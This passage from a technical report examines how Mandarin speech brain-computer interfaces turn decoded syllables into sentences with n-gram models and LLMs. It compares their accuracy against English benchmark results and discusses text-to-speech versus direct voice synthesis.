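Qian and colleagues' system of 2025 worked in much the same way, except that it also had decoded tones. Its beam search combined the neural probabilities of the ten leading candidate characters with those of its 3-gram model. For "The room is warm", a 3-gram model calculates:

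P(房) × P(间 | 房) × P(很 | 房间) × P(暖 | 间很) × P(和 | 很暖)

Each factor is the probability of a character given, at most, the two before it. That context is enough to get the last character right. 和 is usually pronounced *hé* and means "and", but in 暖和 ("warm") it is pronounced *huo*. As long as the dictionary lists *huo* as a pronunciation of 和, the 暖 just before it makes 和 the obvious choice.

Two characters of context are often too few. In 妈妈昨天打电话说她病了 ("Mum phoned yesterday to say she was ill"), the word for "she" sounds exactly like the word for "he". The clue is 妈妈 ("Mum") at the start of the sentence, which an LLM can use, but a 3-gram model choosing the pronoun can use only the two preceding characters, 话说.

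Keyboard software also relies on the user to type the right syllables. According to *Acoustic Inspired Brain-to-Sentence Decoder for Logosyllabic Language*, most Pinyin input methods don't correct a faulty sequence but produce something that resembles a sentence. Given *tian jian hen nu huo*, such software may well return a nonsensical sentence about fury in the fields. Someone typing would see the mistake and fix a letter or two, but a patient with an implant would have to attempt the words again.

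### The Westlake decoder

That paper comes from Westlake University and a hospital in Hangzhou. Its system, tested on four people with epilepsy, kept the keyboard software but added an LLM to check the results. The researchers trained the neural decoder on 407 syllables, the same number the start-up 西湖灵犀 uses.

For each syllable, the decoder passes on its three most probable initials and three most probable tones, which makes nine combinations. For a five-character sentence, that gives 9⁵, or about 59,000, possible sequences. A 5-gram model, trained on billions of characters of web text, scores these sequences and keeps the best 50. Unusually for a language model, its vocabulary consists of the 84 possible pairs of an initial and a tone, with no characters or complete syllables, and it has learned which pairs tend to follow which.

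The system then sends only the initials to Google's Pinyin conversion service. Chinese typists use the same shortcut, entering the first letter of each syllable and letting the keyboard fill in the rest. "The room is warm" becomes *f j h n h*. The service returns two suggestions for each of the 50 sequences, making 100 candidate sentences.

Finally, the LLM Chinese-LLaMA-7B calculates the perplexity of each candidate, a measure that falls as the text becomes more probable. The system outputs the candidate with the lowest perplexity. All the candidates for a given sentence have the same number of characters, so this is the one the LLM assigns the highest probability.

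This last step doesn't use the brain signals, so the neural term in the scoring rule has a weight of zero. The initials *f j h n h* also fit 飞机很难画 ("Aeroplanes are hard to draw"), which has different tones and almost entirely different finals. If both sentences reach the final 100, the LLM's choice between them depends only on which is more probable as Chinese text. The paper lists the most probable group of finals among the language model's inputs, but the conversion it describes uses only the initials.

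The design depends on the right initial being among the decoder's top three choices, and the published figures for this are hard to believe. For one participant, the first choice was right 14.7% of the time, but the top three included the right initial 95.0% of the time. The second and third choices would have to together be right about 80% of the time, so at least one would be right far more often than the first. A working classifier should not rank its choices that way. The figures for two other participants have the same problem, which suggests that the top-three rates are too high or measure something else.

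Decoding was more accurate for sentences of four to eight characters than for phrases of two or three, which give the language model little context. This could be a serious drawback for patients, since many urgent messages, such as 喝水 ("drink water"), are that short.

The Westlake system's LLM can only choose among finished sentences. If all 100 contain a mistake, so will the output.

### Training an LLM to turn syllables into sentences

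Yuan and colleagues' LLM writes the sentence itself from the beam search's 20 syllable sequences. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a publicly available model that is small by current standards. Much larger commercial models did better at this task than Qwen did without further training, but they usually run on outside servers. Hospitals often keep patient data on networks with no outside connection, so the researchers wanted a model that could run on site.

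The researchers first had to extend Qwen's vocabulary. An LLM processes text as tokens, which can be whole words or fragments. Qwen already had tokens for 202 of the 416 toneless syllables but would have split the other 214, such as *chong* and *biao*, into pieces. The researchers added tokens for these so that every syllable became a single token.

Post-training then had three stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. None used brain recordings. The researchers took fairly simple sentences from two public Chinese datasets and converted them into toneless syllables, which gave them far more examples than any patient could provide. To reduce computation, they trained a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged.

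In the first stage, translation, the model learned to turn correct syllables into characters. If "The room is warm" were in the training data, the input would be *fang jian hen nuan huo* and the target output would be 房间很暖和. Qwen had already learned a lot about written Chinese, and this stage connected that knowledge to the unfamiliar syllable sequences.

In the second, ranking, the model received 20 versions of a sentence's syllables and learned to pick the three with the fewest errors. Since the datasets contained only correct sentences, the researchers had to create the faulty versions. For each one, they chose a random error rate from zero to 90% and replaced that share of the syllables, rounding the number down. A syllable that formed a word by itself could become any other syllable. If a syllable belonged to a longer word, they replaced the whole word with another that differed by exactly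 one syllable.

For "The room is warm", an error rate of 50% would mean replacing two words. 房间 ("room") could become 田间 ("in the fields"), and 暖和 ("warm") could become 怒火 ("fury"). The result is *tian jian hen nu huo*, the wrong candidate from the earlier example. This imitates the output of a beam search with a word list, where even the mistakes tend to form real words.

The artificial errors don't reflect that a real decoder is more likely to confuse syllables that sound alike, or that each patient's decoder will have its own typical errors. The LLM therefore can't learn from them that, say, a particular patient's *n* often comes out as *l*. Adding each patient's common confusions to the training data might help.

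In the third stage, correction, the model learned to write the right sentence from three candidates. The researchers used the three that the ranking model had picked, even when better ones were available. This trained the model on the kind of imperfect selection it would receive in use.

The finished model runs twice for each sentence. In Yuan and colleagues' example, which may be schematic, the 20 candidates include the correct sequence as well as *tian jian hen nu huo* and *fang sou hen en huo*, which each have two wrong syllables.

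On the first run, the model reduces the 20 sequences to three, keeping the correct one along with *fang jian gang nuan huo* and *fang jian hen nuan xiong*.

On the second run, the model receives these three candidates and writes 房间很暖和. It could probably do so even without the correct sequence, because the candidate with *gang* has the right last syllable and the one with *xiong* has the right middle syllable, so together they contain the whole sentence. This is why the researchers kept three candidates instead of one. Keeping three matters because a completely correct sequence was among the 20 only about 28% of the time when participants spoke.

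This method has no adjustable α. As the paper describes it, the LLM receives the syllable sequences without the decoder's probabilities. During the ranking stage, the researchers also shuffled the candidates, so their order carried no information. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the LLM's input would be the same whether *fang* trailed *tian* by two percentage points or by 50. The balance between the brain signals and knowledge of Chinese depends on the training data. A model trained on badly damaged sequences will tend to depart further from the candidates it receives. If it changed too much, an engineer would have to retrain it rather than simply lower a weight.

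The LLM can also write a sentence that matches none of the candidates. This lets it repair errors that the Westlake design could not, but it can produce fluent sentences that the patient never meant.

Researchers can also train an LLM directly on brain signals, skipping the syllables. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* classifies this approach separately from methods that assemble text out of smaller units. Direct methods work well for recorded speech, but Feghhi and colleagues report that they do substantially worse than conventional decoders for speech implants, probably because there is too little brain data to train them. Decoding syllables first avoids much of this problem, since researchers can train the language model on ordinary text.

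### Waiting for the end of the sentence

Yuan and colleagues' system can't produce any text until the sentence is finished, because the LLM needs the complete sequences. In their experiment, each character took three seconds, including a one-second pause. At that pace, a patient would spend 15 seconds on "The room is warm" before anything appeared on the screen, and until then would not know whether the system was getting it right.

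Decoding single characters as they come is already possible. CenBRAIN Neurotech's *Prof. Mohamad Sawan presented the latest progress of our collaborative project* (2025) describes a later Westlake system that decoded 30 characters a minute, or one every two seconds, with a computing delay of less than 10 milliseconds for each. The team had not yet added an LLM to turn the characters into sentences, but expected to. The computing delay is a smaller problem than having to choose characters before the context needed to identify them has arrived.

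Yuan and colleagues suggest converting syllables into characters incrementally, using both the incomplete sentence and what the system has already decoded. Such a system would need to keep several possible spellings, as LightBeam does for English words that sound the same. "There" is more common than "They're", so a system that immediately chose the more common word could never produce "They're happy." LightBeam therefore keeps up to three spellings for each sequence of sounds. A Mandarin version would probably need more because Mandarin has many homophones.

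It would also have to apply the LLM during the search. LightBeam uses a fast 4-gram model to score each word as it ends, and about once a second an LLM rescores all the surviving candidates:

new score = old score + φ × log P_LLM(text) − ω × log P_4-gram(text)

Here φ (phi) and ω (omega) are the weights of the two language models. The formula replaces the 4-gram model's contribution with the LLM's. In tests on stored recordings from two people with ALS, computation took on average 14% and 6% as long as the speech itself, so the method is fast enough for live use.

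Using the LLM early also improved accuracy. When Feghhi and colleagues applied it only at the end, the share of wrong words rose from 14.2% to 17.2% in one dataset and from 6.4% to 8.3% in the other, probably because the search had already discarded some good candidates. Yuan and colleagues' search finishes discarding candidates before the LLM runs, so using the LLM earlier might help their system too. The gain could be different in Mandarin, and part of the English gain may come from LightBeam's 4-gram model being fairly small.

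The text on the screen would sometimes change. With the invented probabilities used earlier, a patient might see 天 ("sky") after the first syllable, then 房间 ("room") after the second, because the second syllable makes *fang* a more plausible reading of the first. Feghhi and colleagues warn of this "jitter". Speech-recognition software has the same problem. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a common way of handling it, which is to show provisional text, revise it as more audio arrives, and finalise it when the utterance ends.

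Some software finalises text earlier. *Earlybird* (2026) describes a method called LocalAgreement, which finalises text once consecutive passes agree on it. If one pass gives 房间很 and the next gives 房间很暖, the system can finalise the first three characters. This makes the display steadier but delays the text by at least one more pass.

Running the LLM again after every syllable would take more computing. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) describes a speech recogniser that updates its text every 640 milliseconds. Earlier audio doesn't change, so the recogniser can save its calculations and process only the new audio. This would be harder with Yuan and colleagues' method, because the 20 candidates can change from the first syllable onwards as the search continues, making the saved calculations for a changed candidate useless.

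The LLM would also need new training. Yuan and colleagues trained it only on complete sentences, so if it received *fang jian hen*, it might complete the sentence as 房间很大 ("The room is big"). Training on sentences cut off at random points, as Earlybird did with speech, could teach it to stop where the patient has stopped.

The system also has to determine when the sentence is over. In their experiment, Yuan and colleagues set its length in advance. The man in *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis* ended each sentence by trying to squeeze his hand, which the decoder distinguished from attempted speech 98.4% of the time. Until he did, the language model could still change earlier words. After the attempted squeeze, the system added a small LLM's score to the other terms and finalized the sentence.

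A system could also run a fast method and a more accurate one side by side. *BrainWhisperer* (Boccato, Olak and Ferrante, 2026) describes an English decoder that can either write text directly in under 100 milliseconds or use slower language-model rescoring. A Mandarin system could show a quick draft and then correct it. This would suit text on a screen, but the system can't take back a word once a synthetic voice has played it.

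## How much accuracy does the language model add?

Chinese firms said in 2026 that LLMs made their speech implants more accurate than earlier signal analysis did. In the systems they described, however, a neural decoder still analyses the signal, so the LLM can improve only on older software for turning syllables into sentences. To measure that improvement, researchers can give the same decoded syllables to the LLM and the older software and count the errors each makes.

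In Yuan and colleagues' test on spoken Mandarin sentences, their complete LLM system had a CER of 36%, against 49% for software like that in a Pinyin keyboard. The gain is substantial, but the keyboard software was a weak baseline, and the comparison left out the people with the poorest signals. In English, where researchers have tested LLMs against stronger conventional methods, having an LLM choose the final sentence usually improves accuracy by less than one percentage point.

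### Testing an LLM against keyboard software

The 12 participants were epilepsy patients at three Chinese hospitals who each had 7 to 17 depth electrodes. Doctors had positioned the electrodes only to treat the epilepsy, so some participants had few near areas useful for speech. The participants heard and then repeated single characters, which provided the training data, and whole sentences, which the researchers kept for testing.

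Ten participants trained on 49 characters, covering 22 toneless syllables, and were tested on 22 sentences of 4 to 11 characters. Most characters in those sentences were new, but all the syllables had appeared in training. The other two participants trained on 161 characters and had a harder test of 31 sentences, which were up to 16 characters long and also contained unfamiliar syllables.

In the speaking task, the decoder averaged 59.54% accuracy for initials and 50.17% for finals, far above the roughly 12% and 10% expected from guessing. But if the errors were independent, it would get both parts of a syllable right only about 30% of the time, leaving many errors for later software to correct.

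The researchers first used a simple conventional method, converting the beam search's best syllable sequence into characters with Pinyin2Hanzi, a software package that uses a dictionary and a small language model. They then replaced this package with their post-trained LLM and gave the LLM progressively more candidates. The table shows the CER at each stage. Its two middle rows are calculated from the reported improvements.

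| Method | Spoken sentences | Heard sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard-style software, best candidate only | 49.31% | 52.42% |
| LLM, best candidate only | 42.45% | 47.04% |
| LLM, three best candidates from the search | 39.65% | 45.28% |
| LLM picks three of 20 candidates, then writes the sentence | 35.92% | 40.31% |

For a spoken sentence of ten characters, the full system reduces the average number of errors from about five to between three and four. Many of its sentences would still be hard to understand.

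The 6.86-point fall in errors between the first two rows is the clearest evidence that the LLM helps, because both methods received the same syllables. The LLM may have been at a slight disadvantage, since the researchers had trained it to work from three candidates and here gave it one. Switching to the LLM also reduced errors by 5.38 points when participants listened to sentences, so the result does not depend on one task.

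The remaining 6.53 points came from letting the LLM use more of the neural decoder's output. But when the researchers gave an LLM all 20 candidates at once and asked for a sentence, it did no better than with three, probably because the bad candidates obscured the good ones. Having the LLM first pick the three most promising candidates solved this problem.

Older methods can also use several candidates, as Qian and colleagues' 3-gram search did, but Yuan and colleagues did not compare their LLM with such a search. Some of the 6.53 points might therefore be achievable without an LLM, and a good commercial keyboard might also have done better than Pinyin2Hanzi.

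### A large model can do worse than a keyboard

Before post-training, Yuan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a character error rate (CER) of 104.84% for spoken sentences. Small models like this one sometimes produced sentences unrelated to what the person had said.

A version of Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, also without special training, had an error rate of 55.38%, about half that of the small model but still worse than the keyboard software's 49.31%. Whether a system uses an LLM is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy. Ordinary LLMs are trained mostly on normal text, which rarely contains strings of toneless syllables with several mistakes in them.

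The largest commercial models were much more accurate. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best on spoken sentences, with a CER of about 41%, but GPT-5 and Doubao 1.6 were statistically indistinguishable from it. Models developed mainly for Chinese had no clear advantage over those developed mainly for English. The post-trained small model beat the best commercial model by 4.97 points.

That lead may not last. None of the commercial models is newer than 2025, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning because an implant has to respond quickly. They also didn't train the commercial models for the task. The experiment shows that such training can make up for a small model's large disadvantage in size, but a larger model with the same training might do better.

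### How much depends on the brain signals

The sentence results for speaking come from only seven of the 12 participants. Yuan and colleagues included a person only if, on average, more than 10% of the beam search's candidates had fewer than 30% of their syllables wrong. Below that level, nearly all the candidates were so poor that no method could be expected to recover the sentence.

The comparison left out five of the 12 people because their signals were not good enough. This is a reasonable way to compare language models, since a test in which every method fails can't distinguish between them. But including those five people would almost certainly have raised the average error, so 35.92% is a poor estimate of how the system would perform in a new patient.

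Even among the seven, results varied widely. The best participant had a CER of 14.71%, or about one error in every seven characters. Six had rates below 50%, averaging 31.52%, so the seventh's must have been about 62%. With the same LLM, the gap between the best and worst participants was about 48 points, more than three times the improvement the LLM system made over the keyboard software. The harder sentences given to two of the seven may explain part of the gap, but the quality of the recordings probably explains much of it.

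The best result also comes from the easier set of 22 sentences, which contained only 22 of Mandarin's roughly 400 toneless syllables. The search used a word list built from the study's own sentences. These conditions applied equally to the LLM and the keyboard software, so they don't explain why the LLM was more accurate. But they mean error rates would probably be higher in free conversation, where the LLM's advantage could be larger or smaller.

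Yuan and colleagues also tested how much a better neural decoder helps. Their preferred network, NeuroSketch, was more accurate than the next-best network overall by 6.44 percentage points for initials (a relative gain of about 12%) and 7.66 points for finals (about 18%). The share of candidates with fewer than 30% of syllables wrong rose proportionally more, by 80%, from 15.66% to 28.23%. The chance that the 20 candidates included a completely correct sequence more than doubled, from 12.86% to 27.65%.

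The gain grows because errors accumulate over a sentence. If a better decoder makes each syllable 10% more likely to be right, a sequence of seven syllables becomes almost twice as likely to be entirely right, since 1.1⁷ is about 1.95. A modest improvement in neural decoding can therefore give the LLM much more accurate input. The researchers did not report how many points this gain took off the final CER, so their study does not allow a direct comparison between the benefits of a better neural decoder and a better language model.

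### Does decoding the tone help?

Yuan and colleagues left tone out of their system after finding that it made the candidates worse. With toneless syllables, 28.23% of candidates for spoken sentences had error rates below 30%. When the search included decoded tones, this fell to 10.09%. The chance of finding a completely correct sequence among the 20 candidates fell from 27.65% to 7.69%.

The main cause was the low tone accuracy of 58%. If errors were independent, the decoder would get every tone right in only about 2% of seven-syllable sentences. With 95% tone accuracy, it would do so in 70%.

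However, the comparison puts tones at a disadvantage, because a syllable with the right initial and final but the wrong tone presumably counts as an error when tones are included and as correct when they are left out. A correct sequence with tones is also more useful, because it leaves the LLM with far fewer possible characters. Comparing the finished sentences would be the fairest test, but the researchers reported the effect of tone only on the candidates.

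Unreliable tone predictions can still be useful if the system treats them as probabilities. Suppose a patient says "I want soup" (我要汤), which differs from "I want sugar" (我要糖) only in the last tone. An LLM may assign both sentences the same probability. If the decoder gives the high, level tone of "soup" a probability of 58% and each of the other three tones 14%, "soup" is about four times as likely as "sugar". The system would then choose "soup" with roughly 80% confidence instead of 50%.

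Yuan and colleagues' LLM could not use tone in this way because it received only syllable sequences, without the decoder's probabilities. Their results show that an LLM can often work without tone when a sentence provides enough context. They give less reason for confidence about short requests, where one tone may be the only difference between two sensible meanings.

By contrast, 李 and 王 report that the team working with StairMed placed one set of electrodes in an area that carries signals for the movements of speech and another in an area that carries signals for tone. The system decodes both sets of signals and combines them.

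Electrode placement is the most likely reason for the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues had to use electrodes that doctors had placed to investigate epilepsy, while the StairMed team could choose an area for its tone signals. Tone accuracy varied widely among Yuan and colleagues' participants, with a 95% interval from 35% to 92.5%, possibly because some people's electrodes happened to be in the right place. The low average therefore doesn't mean that tone is impossible to decode.

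Tone may also be harder to detect without electrodes placed specifically to record it. *CAT-Net* (2025), a study using scalp sensors, describes the brain signals related to pitch as subtle and spread over a wide area. This is only indirect support, because scalp recordings are much less precise than those from implants, but it fits Qian and colleagues' suspicion that their electrodes had not fully covered the area that controls the larynx.

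The amount of training may also matter. Most of Yuan and colleagues' participants provided two to three hours of data in a single day, whereas the woman with the StairMed implant trained for more than a month. With more examples, a decoder could learn tone signals too faint to detect in a short session.

None of this shows that the second implant improves the finished text. Inside BCI notes that the StairMed results come from one patient and have not appeared in a paper. The team could test whether the second implant helps by decoding the same recordings with and without the tone signals, leaving the LLM unchanged. If accuracy barely fell without them, implanting a second set of electrodes for tone alone would be hard to justify.

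### What English results add

Research on English offers better evidence on what each part of a system contributes because several teams have used the same recordings, from two public competitions called Brain-to-Text '24 and '25. Each competition provides recordings from one person with ALS who tried to say more than 10,000 sentences. Both people have impaired speech, unlike the epilepsy patients in the Mandarin study, so they are more like the patients who would use an implant.

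The competitions rank systems by word error rate (WER), which works like CER but counts words. These rankings can't be used to measure how much an LLM helped because, as *Brain-to-Language Decoding* points out, the competing systems share test sentences but differ in their training and language resources. The useful comparisons change only one part of a system.

Without a language model, the output can be very poor. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (2026) describes a neural decoder that produced English letters directly and got 23.80% of them wrong on the '25 recordings. If its errors were independent, it would spell only about a quarter of five-letter words correctly.

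But the language model that fixes such errors does not have to be large. In *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system on the '25 recordings with and without a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four. The 5-gram reduced the WER from 6.81% to 2.57%, removing more than 60% of the errors. Even without the 5-gram, the system had some knowledge of English, because it wrote its text with part of Whisper, a speech-recognition model. The full contribution of language knowledge was therefore probably larger.

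The WER depended heavily on how well the language model matched the test sentences. With a 5-gram poorly matched to the test, it fell only to 6.24%. Feghhi and colleagues adapted an LLM to the kinds of sentences in the competitions, and without this adaptation the WER on the '25 recordings rose from 6.36% to 7.26%. A patient talking about relatives, medicines and private jokes may therefore get less help from a language model than a participant reading sentences of a familiar type.

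#### Adding an LLM to a conventional language model

*Jev Matches 7B Language Models for Speech-Neuroprosthesis Rescoring* (Cinà, 2026) isolated the effect of an LLM at the last step. A published neural decoder and a 3-gram model produced up to 100 candidate sentences for each recording. Different models then rescored the same lists, and Cinà compared their choices on 978 test sentences from the '25 participant.

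With no rescoring, the WER was 8.09%. Two LLMs with about 7 billion parameters, OPT-6.7b and Qwen2.5-7B, reduced it to 7.80% and 7.75%, but these differences could be due to chance. The LLMs helped more after Cinà gave the neural decoder more weight relative to the 3-gram. The rates then fell to 7.20% and 7.42%, and these improvements were statistically reliable.

The correct sentence was in 89% of the candidate lists, and choosing the best candidate every time would have lowered the WER by 5.6 points, to 2.5%. The LLMs lowered it by only 0.3 to 0.9 points. The neural decoder and 3-gram had already ranked the correct sentence first 68% of the time, and in the remaining cases the LLM often could not identify which plausible sentence the person had meant.

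Cinà also tried prompting OPT and Qwen to pick the most natural sentence from a labelled list, but this failed because their answers depended on where a sentence stood in the list. When they picked a sentence other than the decoder's first choice, it was correct at most 2.4% of the time. Yuan and colleagues used a similar Qwen model for a similar task, picking three candidates out of 20. Their model may have succeeded because they had trained it for this task with the candidates in random order.

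Jev, a commercial model designed to choose among fixed options, reached 7.46% before the readjustment and 6.93% after. It did better than both LLMs, but the differences were too small to establish that it is the better model. A specialised model could therefore do this part of the job about as well as a general LLM, or better.

LightBeam gained about two points from using its LLM during the search, more than the small gains Cinà found, because LightBeam's small 4-gram model leaves more room for the LLM to improve accuracy. The standard system uses a very large 5-gram model during the search and an LLM at the end. LightBeam reduced the WER only from 6.72% to 6.47% compared with that system when both used the same neural decoder.

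LightBeam improved accuracy only slightly. Its bigger advantage was that it needed about 12 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 318 for the standard system. The LLM in LightBeam serves largely to replace the huge 5-gram model, which makes it more practical to run a decoder on a patient's own equipment.

#### Improving the neural decoder

Changing the neural decoder had a larger effect. When Feghhi and colleagues kept LightBeam the same and replaced the competition's standard neural network with a transformer, the WER fell from 6.47% to 4.59%. LLMs also use transformers, but this one processed brain signals. On the '24 recordings, the same replacement reduced the WER from 9.37% to 8.08%.

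Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding*, first trained a transformer on 367 hours of brain recordings from people and monkeys, mostly from arm movements rather than speech. They then trained it to recognise English speech sounds and connected it to the same kind of language system as the standard network, with a 5-gram and an LLM for rescoring. The WER fell from 9.76% to 6.35% on the '24 recordings and from 6.67% to 4.06% on the '25 recordings.

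The table below collects the 2025 results. The studies used different parts of the dataset, so the changes within each row are more informative than differences in starting rates between rows.

| What changed | What stayed the same | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Added a well-matched 5-gram (Feng and colleagues) | Neural decoder | 6.81% → 2.57% |
| Added a 7-billion-parameter LLM at the end (Cinà) | Candidate sentences | 8.09% → 7.20–7.80% |
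| Used LightBeam instead of the standard search (Feghhi and colleagues) | Neural decoder | 6.72% → 6.47% |
| Used a transformer to read the signals (Feghhi and colleagues) | LightBeam | 6.47% → 4.59% |
| Used a pretrained transformer to read the signals (Zhang and colleagues) | Type of language system | 6.67% → 4.06% |

In these tests, a good conventional language model and a better neural decoder each improved accuracy a lot, while adding an LLM to a conventional language model improved it only a little. All the figures in the table come from one man's recordings, but both changes of neural decoder also improved accuracy for the '24 participant.

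LLMs may be more useful for combining the results of several neural decoders. Zhang and colleagues trained multiple versions of their network, which made somewhat different mistakes, and had an LLM merge the resulting sentences. This reduced the WER from 4.06% to 1.76% on the '25 recordings and from 6.35% to 5.10% on the '24 recordings. However, the experiment added the extra decoders and the LLM together. Several decoders provide more information than one, so the LLM doesn't account for all of the improvement.

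Having an LLM write text directly from brain activity worked less well. Zhang and colleagues' direct system had a WER of 11.06% on the '25 recordings, compared with 4.06% when the same pretrained network first identified speech sounds. Feng and colleagues found that using a larger model to write the text did not reliably improve accuracy. The best result with Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters, was a WER of 10.52%. A Whisper model about a thirtieth of that size reached 6.81%, probably because it was trained on speech and therefore better suited to speech-related brain signals.

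### Why the gain may be larger in Mandarin

The English results should not be applied directly to Chinese, because Mandarin's many homophones give a language model more ambiguity to resolve. The context needed to tell them apart is often too far away for a 3-gram or 5-gram model to use.

The candidates were also much worse in Yuan and colleagues' Mandarin study. Cinà's lists contained the exact sentence 89% of the time, so the LLM mostly had to choose it. In the Mandarin study, the 20 candidates included a completely correct syllable sequence only about 28% of the time across all 12 participants. The LLM therefore often had to repair a sentence, which gave it more opportunity to improve the result.

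Other evidence suggests that language models help most when the brain signals are weak. Feng and colleagues gave three neural decoders the same 5-gram. The most accurate decoder gained 4.24 points, while the two weaker ones gained 6.71 (a transformer) and 5.52. The exact gains are uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives a lower starting error for what seems to be the same transformer, which would reduce its gain to about 4.8 points. With either figure, the most accurate decoder gained least but still made the fewest errors.

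In *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG*, Maghsoudi, Kankanala and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern using magnetic sensors outside the head. A language model improved decoding more for imagined speech than for heard speech, which produced stronger brain signals. Decoding imagined speech also worked best with more weight on the language model and less on the brain signals.

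When a patient's signals are faint, an LLM may therefore improve accuracy a lot partly because the neural decoder could identify so little. As implants and neural decoders improve, the LLM's contribution could shrink, so the 94.7% accuracy that NeuroXess announced for decoding without an LLM is less surprising than it may sound, especially since such a system can still use a small conventional language model. To show what an LLM adds to their systems, the Chinese firms would need to publish results from the same recordings with the LLM, with a good conventional model, and with neither.

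## How do decoded signals become a voice?

In the Chinese implants that have produced live audio, a computer first decodes text and then reads it aloud. American researchers have also built implants that skip the text and turn brain signals into sound while the person is still trying to speak. Reading out text gives clearer words because a language model can correct them first. Turning signals directly into sound is much faster and can convey tone of voice, but listeners still miss many of the words.

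### Reading decoded text aloud

The system that Huashan tested with StairMed's implant turns brain signals into text, then speech. According to *“我的生活有奔头了”，中国学者让渐冻症患者“说话”* (江庆龄, 2026), an LLM with tens of billions of parameters corrects the decoded characters, and the corrected text appears on a screen. 李 and 王 report that a text-to-speech program then reads it in a voice that imitates the patient's own before she had ALS. According to 江庆龄, she used to teach young children, and as the disease progressed even her husband could understand only a small part of what she said.

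To clone a voice, the software needs recordings of the person. It extracts the qualities that make the voice recognisable and applies them to whatever text it receives. The patient's brain signals determine the words but not how the voice sounds, so a wrongly decoded sentence sounds just as much like her as a correct one.

The team reports text accuracy of over 95% when she voices her attempts and over 90% when she stays silent. The speech could be slightly more accurate, because some homophone errors disappear when a computer reads the text aloud. If the LLM writes "he" instead of "she", for example, the text is wrong but the speech is right, because the two words sound the same in Mandarin. Tone errors remain, so the voice may still clearly say "sugar" instead of "soup".

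Text also loses the speaker's intonation. 你要走 can be a statement ("You're leaving") or, with a different intonation, a question ("You're leaving?"). The characters are the same, so a program that receives only text can tell the two apart only by punctuation or context.

The other drawback is delay. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* describes an English system that decodes a speech sound every 80 milliseconds and shows words on a screen as its user, a man with ALS, tries to say them. The synthetic voice, modelled on his own, starts only when the sentence is finished. Waiting gives the language models the whole sentence to work with. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review, puts the system's word accuracy at 97.5% over more than eight months, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words.

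### Turning brain signals directly into sound

In direct synthesis, a network predicts what the voice should sound like at each moment, including its pitch and how its energy is spread across low and high frequencies. A program called a vocoder then converts these features into a sound wave. Because the system doesn't need to identify words, it can produce sound without waiting for a word to end.

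In 2025, Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, demonstrated this with a 45-year-old man with ALS. According to Scientific American's *Brain Implant Lets Man with ALS Speak and Sing*, their software processed signals from 256 electrodes every 10 milliseconds and decoded the sounds he was trying to make, rather than words or phonemes (the separate speech sounds that make up words). The software therefore had no step at which a language model could choose between words.

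UC Davis' *First-of-its-kind technology helps man with ALS ‘speak’ in real time* reports a delay of 25 milliseconds before the sound reached the loudspeaker, about as long as people normally take to hear their own voice. Scientific American reports 10 milliseconds, which probably leaves out the time needed to play the sound.

At this speed, the man could interrupt people. He could also turn a statement into a question, stress a particular word and hum notes at three pitches. He produced made-up words and interjections such as "hmm", which a system with a fixed vocabulary can't produce. The review *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* adds that he could use the sound of the voice to guide what he did next, and that coughing or nearby conversation rarely triggered false speech.

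The drawback was that listeners understood just under 60% of the synthesised words, though they understood only 4% when he spoke without the implant. Listeners recognised 80% of words from the earlier direct system, described in *Online speech synthesis using a chronically implanted brain–computer interface* (Angrick, Luo and colleagues, 2024), but it had a vocabulary of only six words.

The Davis participant is almost certainly the man who reached 97.5% word accuracy with text, since his disease, trial and four implanted electrode arrays all match. Comparing the two results is therefore unusually informative, although one measures errors in text and the other measures what listeners understood. Decoding to text produced far more reliable words from much the same brain signals. The language models probably explain much of the difference, but the text decoder could also use signals from a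 longer period to identify each word.

Accuracy may matter more than immediacy for everyday use. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man of the same age, with the same kind of implant, who uses it independently on his own computer. His system uses a text decoder.

#### A voice for someone who makes no sound

Kaylo Littlejohn, Cheol Jun Cho and colleagues published the other American streaming system of 2025. Their participant, Ann, has severe paralysis and cannot vocalise, so they had no audio of her attempts to speak to train a network on.

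The researchers generated the missing audio. According to Ellery, writing for the University of California, Ann silently tried to say sentences shown on a screen, and a text-to-speech model produced a spoken version of each one. The network learned to match her brain signals to this artificial speech. The researchers also used her voice from before her injury to make the output sound like her.

This system produced its first sound within a second of the brain signal marking the start of an attempt to speak. The group's previous system had taken about eight seconds to produce a sentence. Scientific American says earlier implants streamed speech "within three seconds", which may be a different measurement of this system's delay.

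The clarity of the speech is harder to judge, because Ellery reports that it was as accurate as the previous system's but gives no error rate. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* gives a word error rate of 25% for the previous system, but that figure is for text, and the system's synthesised speech may well have been harder to understand. The new network could also produce 26 words missing from its training data, such as "Alpha" and "Bravo", so it had learned something about the sounds within words. It could not yet convey changes in pitch and loudness.

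Ellery's account also leaves open whether a language model helped. One of the senior researchers compares the method to the algorithms behind Siri and Alexa. Speech recognisers of that kind often have a component that predicts the next sound or word from the previous ones, much like a small language model. Scimex's *Device translates nonverbal woman's thoughts into speech in real time* lists one demonstration of streaming synthesis and another in which the computer decoded text and read it out bit by bit, so the team had tried both ways of producing a voice.

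#### What would change in Mandarin

Direct synthesis could suit Mandarin in one respect, because a system that produces only sound doesn't have to choose between characters that sound the same. Listeners work out which word is meant, so there would be much less need for a language model.

But the system would have to get Mandarin's tones right, whereas English is still understandable in a flat voice. The decoders in the studies by Yuan and colleagues and by Qian and colleagues often got tones wrong. The Davis participant's humming shows that electrodes in the motor cortex can pick up some control of pitch, but a Mandarin speaker has to complete a tone within a fraction of a second.

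### ShanghaiTech's attempt to combine the two

In *High-fidelity neural speech reconstruction through an efficient acoustic-linguistic dual-pathway framework* (eLife, 2026), Li, Guo and colleagues tried to get both natural sound and clear words from the same recordings. Most of the researchers work in Shanghai, and Yuanning Li, who led the study, also worked on the NeuroXess and StairMed projects.

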